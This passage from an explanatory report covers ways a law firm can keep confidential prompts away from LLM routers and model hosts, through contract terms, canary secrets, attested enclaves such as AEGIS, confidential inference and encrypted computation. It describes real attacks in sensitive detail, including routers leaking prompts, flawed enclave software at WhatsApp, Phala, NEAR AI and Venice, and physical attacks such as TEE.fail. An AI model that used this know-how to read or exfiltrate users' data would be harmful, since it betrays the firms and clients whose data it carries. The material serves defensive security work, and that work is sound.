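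A processor needs the firm's written permission to use subcontractors. If the permission is general, the processor must announce each new subcontractor so that the firm can object. The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor, and it remains liable to the firm if the subcontractor fails to meet them. A router that secretly forwards prompts to a marketplace, as one did in the Dragos study, would probably breach these terms whenever the prompts contained personal data covered by the GDPR.

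The right to audit a vendor is of limited use because large vendors usually offer an outside auditor's report instead of an inspection. The report describes the vendor's procedures over a past period, and it probably wouldn't reveal an intruder the vendor hasn't noticed.

Like the GDPR's data minimisation rule, Article 28 covers only personal data, so the firm has to make sure the contract also protects its clients' business secrets. It should also check the vendor's promises for exceptions. OpenAI's ZDR promise, for example, excludes images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

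### One canary for each path

The firm can run a canary test like Dragos's without a vendor's help, planting a different secret on each path through the pipeline. Using one secret per path is more specific than using one per vendor, because a request sent through a router may reach companies that a direct request doesn't. The table shows a small test for the Northgate pipeline.

| Secret | Where the firm sends it | Whom to suspect if someone uses only this secret |
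|---|---|---|
| A | Directly to the model host | The model host |
| B | To the same host, through a router | The router or a company it forwards to |
| C | To the tracing service, in an invented trace | The tracing service |
| D | To the calendar service, in an invented entry | The calendar service |
| E | To no vendor | The firm itself |

Secret E is the control. The firm creates and stores it exactly like the others but never sends it out. If someone uses E, the leak is in the firm's own systems, and a use of A is no longer evidence against the model host.

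Stray copies of the secrets can ruin the test. If the application also sends a trace of request A to the tracing service, either company could have leaked A, so the firm has to turn off tracing for that request. It should keep the secrets out of email and chat programs, which may open links to make previews. It should also disable the model's web search, since the model might open a planted link just to answer the question.

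The bait should suit the reader the firm is worried about. Someone who wants to know about the deal might ignore a planted password but open a link to a "Halden data room", which leads to an empty page that records each visit.

The firm then needs an alarm for every secret. It can test the alarm by using a spare secret itself. The alarm should record the time, network address and program name, because these details can connect separate incidents. Cornelißen reports that the thief in the Dragos study also created user accounts and enabled models on Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, and began using an AI attack tool called ARTEX on 1 November. Dragos recommends watching for two program names that the tool sends, neither of which was on any public list.

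Some of Dragos's canaries triggered weeks or months after it sent them, so the firm should keep the alarms running for a long time. It should also send new canaries regularly, because an intruder who copies traffic for one hour will miss a canary sent the next day. The canaries should be mixed with ordinary requests, since a vendor that recognises test traffic can behave well for the test.

### What a triggered or silent canary shows

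A triggered canary shows that a person or an automated system, such as MiniMax's scanner, used the secret. It doesn't show which company on the path leaked it. If the routed secret is used but the direct one isn't, the firm can send 20 new secrets by each path. If several of the routed secrets trigger and none of the direct ones do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose readers at a vendor see a share *q* of the prompts and use a share *u* of the secrets they find. If the chances are independent, the probability that *n* canaries all stay silent is

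(1 − *q* × *u*)ⁿ.

If none of 300 canaries is triggered, the firm can be 95% confident that *q* × *u* is below about 1%. This doesn't put a limit on *q* alone, because if *u* = 0, the vendor's staff could read everything without triggering a canary.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the firm initially sees a 10% chance that someone at the vendor reads prompts, and that such a reader would set off a canary 30% of the time. After a silent test, the chance is

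(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%,

so the test has hardly changed anything. If the canary triggers, and false alarms happen in one test in 1,000, the chance rises to about 97%.

### How attestation works

A barrier called an attested enclave can give the firm evidence before it sends any text. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner and operating system are supposed to be unable to read. Attestation lets a client check which program is running there. It works in five steps:

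1. The client obtains the program's source code, builds it by a published recipe, and computes a hash of the result. This hash is the expected measurement.
2. The hardware loads the program into the enclave and measures what it actually loaded.
3. The client sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate the enclave uses for encrypted connections.
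4. The client checks the signature against the hardware maker's or cloud company's root key. It also checks that debugging is off and that the measurement, random number and certificate are the ones it expects.
5. If every check passes, the client encrypts the text for that certificate and sends it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The random number stops a dishonest host from replaying an old statement, and the certificate stops it from attaching a genuine statement to a connection that ends somewhere else. A client that checks the statement after sending its prompt has already disclosed the prompt, so the check has to come first.

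Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. A program that published every prompt would pass all five steps if the client had approved its measurement, so someone has to read the source before the client approves it.

### AEGIS, a router that forwards text without showing it to its operator

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a router built on this principle. It splits an ordinary router's work between an enclave and the router company's own server. The client's encrypted connection ends in the enclave, which forwards the request to the model host and relays the reply. The server handles accounts, scheduling, billing and stored credentials. A small program on the client's machine runs the attestation checks and sends the prompt only if they pass.

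The server and the enclave exchange a fixed set of 18 fields, none of which can carry prompt text or a network address. The server can specify a model host by name, but the enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of its measured code. With three permitted destinations, the server's choice conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request. A dishonest router company can therefore make requests fail or choose among approved hosts, but it can't send the Northgate prompt to any other host.

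AEGIS has an explicit leakage function. The table applies it to the Northgate request.

| Item that AEGIS leaks | What the router company could learn |
|---|---|
| Lengths of the request and reply | Roughly how much contract text the firm sent |
| Timing and rhythm | When the lawyer asked, and that the assistant paused for a tool |
| Sizes of the encrypted records | The approximate size of each streamed piece |
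| Token usage | Exact input and output counts |
| Status, interruptions and retries | Whether a call failed or stopped early |
| Credential, account and host | That the law firm sent the request, and where it went |
| Server name and network address | The model host's address |

The trusted relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to review. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest comparable open gateway has 10,434. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the relay and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The trial was very small, and the 851 lines exclude the enclave toolkit and base software, which must also be sound.

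For small requests, AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without an enclave adds 3.7, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds. A typical model call takes about a second. The delay grows with request size and reaches 183 milliseconds at 4 megabytes, as when a user attaches images.

AEGIS still gives the model host the full prompt. The sizes and timings also remain visible, and the router company is better placed to exploit them than a network carrier because it handles every connection and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. AEGIS repackages the reply to the client, which removes any padding the model host added. Padding inside the enclave would help, and the router company couldn't switch it off, but Xie and colleagues leave this for future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

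A firm that buys directly from the model host doesn't need AEGIS. AEGIS is more useful to an operator that needs several hosts and doesn't want to manage an account with each.

### Attested model hosting

To keep the model host's staff from reading the prompt, the model itself has to run in protected hardware, including a protected graphics processor. Meta does this for some WhatsApp AI features, such as message summaries, using hardware from AMD and Nvidia.

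OpenAI is testing something similar for business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company introduced the feature at its developer conference on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. The hardware is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI during processing, and customers are supposed to be able to verify this. The product is still in alpha and has no published price, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, 2026).

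Phoenix describes Anthropic's arrangement for keeping safety data in the customer's own storage as part of the same trend. The customer holds the encryption keys and receives the alerts, without review by Anthropic's staff. This protects stored data. Confidential inference, which seals the machine that runs the model, is a different protection, and Anthropic has published a separate paper on it.

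Several smaller companies already sell attested access to open models. Phala's *Private Inference* describes an attested gateway that connects to attested model servers run by Phala and others, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI. The client checks the gateway and the gateway checks the model server, so no unattested server along the way handles readable text. Attested hosts still have a tiny share of the market, and Miller estimates that they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. An operator that reaches an attested host through an unattested router still reveals its text to that router.

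### Attacks that leave the attestation valid

Most of the flaws found in 2026 were in the software around or inside the enclave. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them severe, that the security company Trail of Bits found before the feature's launch. WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after the hardware took its measurement. A malicious employee could have used them to make the enclave run extra code, such as code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed.

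WhatsApp's attestation statements also lacked a fresh random number. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its statement and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the old statement to users indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems. In total, it fully resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

A missing check on the client's side can be just as serious. Cure53 (2026), another security company, tested ExpressVPN's AI service and found that the software did not verify the signature on the attestation. Without that check, a client can't tell the hardware's attestation from a forged one.

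Phala had two problems in its own operations. In June, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management system to change the start-up scripts on other customers' protected machines and copy the secrets stored there. Phala says the attestation chain was unaffected, but the attacker still got the secrets. The server breached in the autumn was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and Miller reports that the attacker also needed to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

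NEAR AI's enclave was working, but the attacker got in through SGLang, the open-source program that served the models. NEAR AI explains that confidential computing keeps out the company that runs the machine but doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside the enclave. Miller traced the attack to an administrative function that didn't require a password, as it should have, and a second flaw that let outsiders reach that function. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password in August but hadn't seen how an attacker could exploit it.

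A third case is Venice, a reseller of attested models. Its system encrypted answers with a key that travelled outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could have replaced the key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these companies share, so their customers can't assume anyone competent has checked it.

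### Physical attacks and forged statements

Enclaves are supposed to protect data from the company that runs the machine, but that company has physical access to the hardware. Schneier (2025) discusses three attacks published in 2025 in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Battering RAM and Wiretap work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. TEE.fail takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. The attacker attaches a device to the memory connection, watches the encrypted traffic and infers secret keys.

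The most dangerous of these is the key that signs attestations, because a thief can use it to vouch for other machines. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, even a computer with a non-Intel processor could then pass as a protected Intel one. A dishonest host could extract the key from a single server and run its customers' requests on ordinary hardware. Nvidia's attestation reports also aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can use a valid report from another graphics processor.

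Xie and colleagues put physical attacks out of scope, and Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced ones. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. A customer would expect this of a product that promises to hide data from the host. The risk varies between hosts, since a technician at a large cloud company would have to get past guards and cameras, whereas an anonymous seller with a server at home could take as long as necessary.

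A client therefore also needs to know where the machine is, and Phala (2025) concedes that attestation alone doesn't show this. Meta restricts which processors its system trusts and publishes a list of authorised machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Proof of Cloud, in which outside witnesses confirm that an enclave belongs to a particular cloud operator. It also reports that Google Cloud's attestations for Intel's and AMD's current enclave systems contained no real endorsement from Google.

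### Computing on encrypted text

Cryptography can hide a prompt from the host without trusting any hardware on the host's side. With fully homomorphic encryption, the firm encrypts the prompt, the host runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the firm can decrypt the answer. The host can do this because operations on encrypted numbers carry over to the hidden ones:

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) = *a* + *b*,

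where ⊕ is the encrypted version of addition. Multiplication has an encrypted version too. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, but the encrypted versions take far longer, and the model's other steps need approximations built from many of them.

Secure multiparty computation splits each number into shares and gives each server one share. To hide 41 from two servers, the firm could give one of them 1,017 and the other −976, which add up to 41. To add hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares, but multiplying them requires the servers to exchange messages. If the servers pool their shares, they can recover the original numbers.

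Both methods are far too slow for the firm's assistant. PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 212-token answer about clause 14 would take nearly 18 hours. THOR, a homomorphic system from 2024, needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run 128 tokens through BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters. Newer systems are faster, but even one a hundred times faster than PUMA would take about 11 minutes to produce the same answer. Encrypted computation suits smaller jobs, such as searching embeddings.

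A firm that trusts neither the host nor the host's hardware would do better to buy its own machines. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for running models in-house costs $6,950, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the OpenRouter affair. Dragos thinks that, for most teams, running models in-house makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

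### Protections that vendors have a reason to adopt

Router operators have little reason to give up access to their customers' text. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that detecting bad routers won't solve the problem and that a workable defence has to suit users, router operators and model providers. It combines existing mechanisms into a series of stages, each of which should benefit its adopters immediately. A prototype compatible with LiteLLM improved users' privacy with what the proposal calls acceptable overhead.

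If a protection works only once everyone has adopted it, nobody gains by going first. The staged approach addresses this problem, and AEGIS avoids it in a similar way, because model hosts don't have to change anything and a router that publishes its measurement can show customers something its competitors can't.

But routers also use the text for legitimate purposes, such as converting formats, choosing a model to suit the question or screening for illegal material. A sealed router could do these things only inside the enclave, which would make the trusted code longer and harder to review. *VeriRouter* (2026) instead lets a router prove cryptographically that it chose a model and modified a request according to the rules, without revealing the router's private data to the client. This can expose a router that breaks them, but the router still reads the prompt.

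The proposal may also underestimate the effect of detection. OpenRouter and MiniMax both acted within days of Dragos's report. Phala had been handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, by Miller's figures, and received none after 11 November. Losing that much business gives a host a strong reason to improve its security, but detection does less to deter an anonymous marketplace seller, who can reopen under another name.

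Attested hosts' small share of OpenRouter's traffic suggests that customers have so far had little interest in them. Phoenix expects such protection to become a requirement for selling to businesses, and law firms, banks and hospitals could make it one by writing it into their contracts. They would also have to run the client's checks on every connection, because a host that knew nobody was checking could save money by leaving the protection off.
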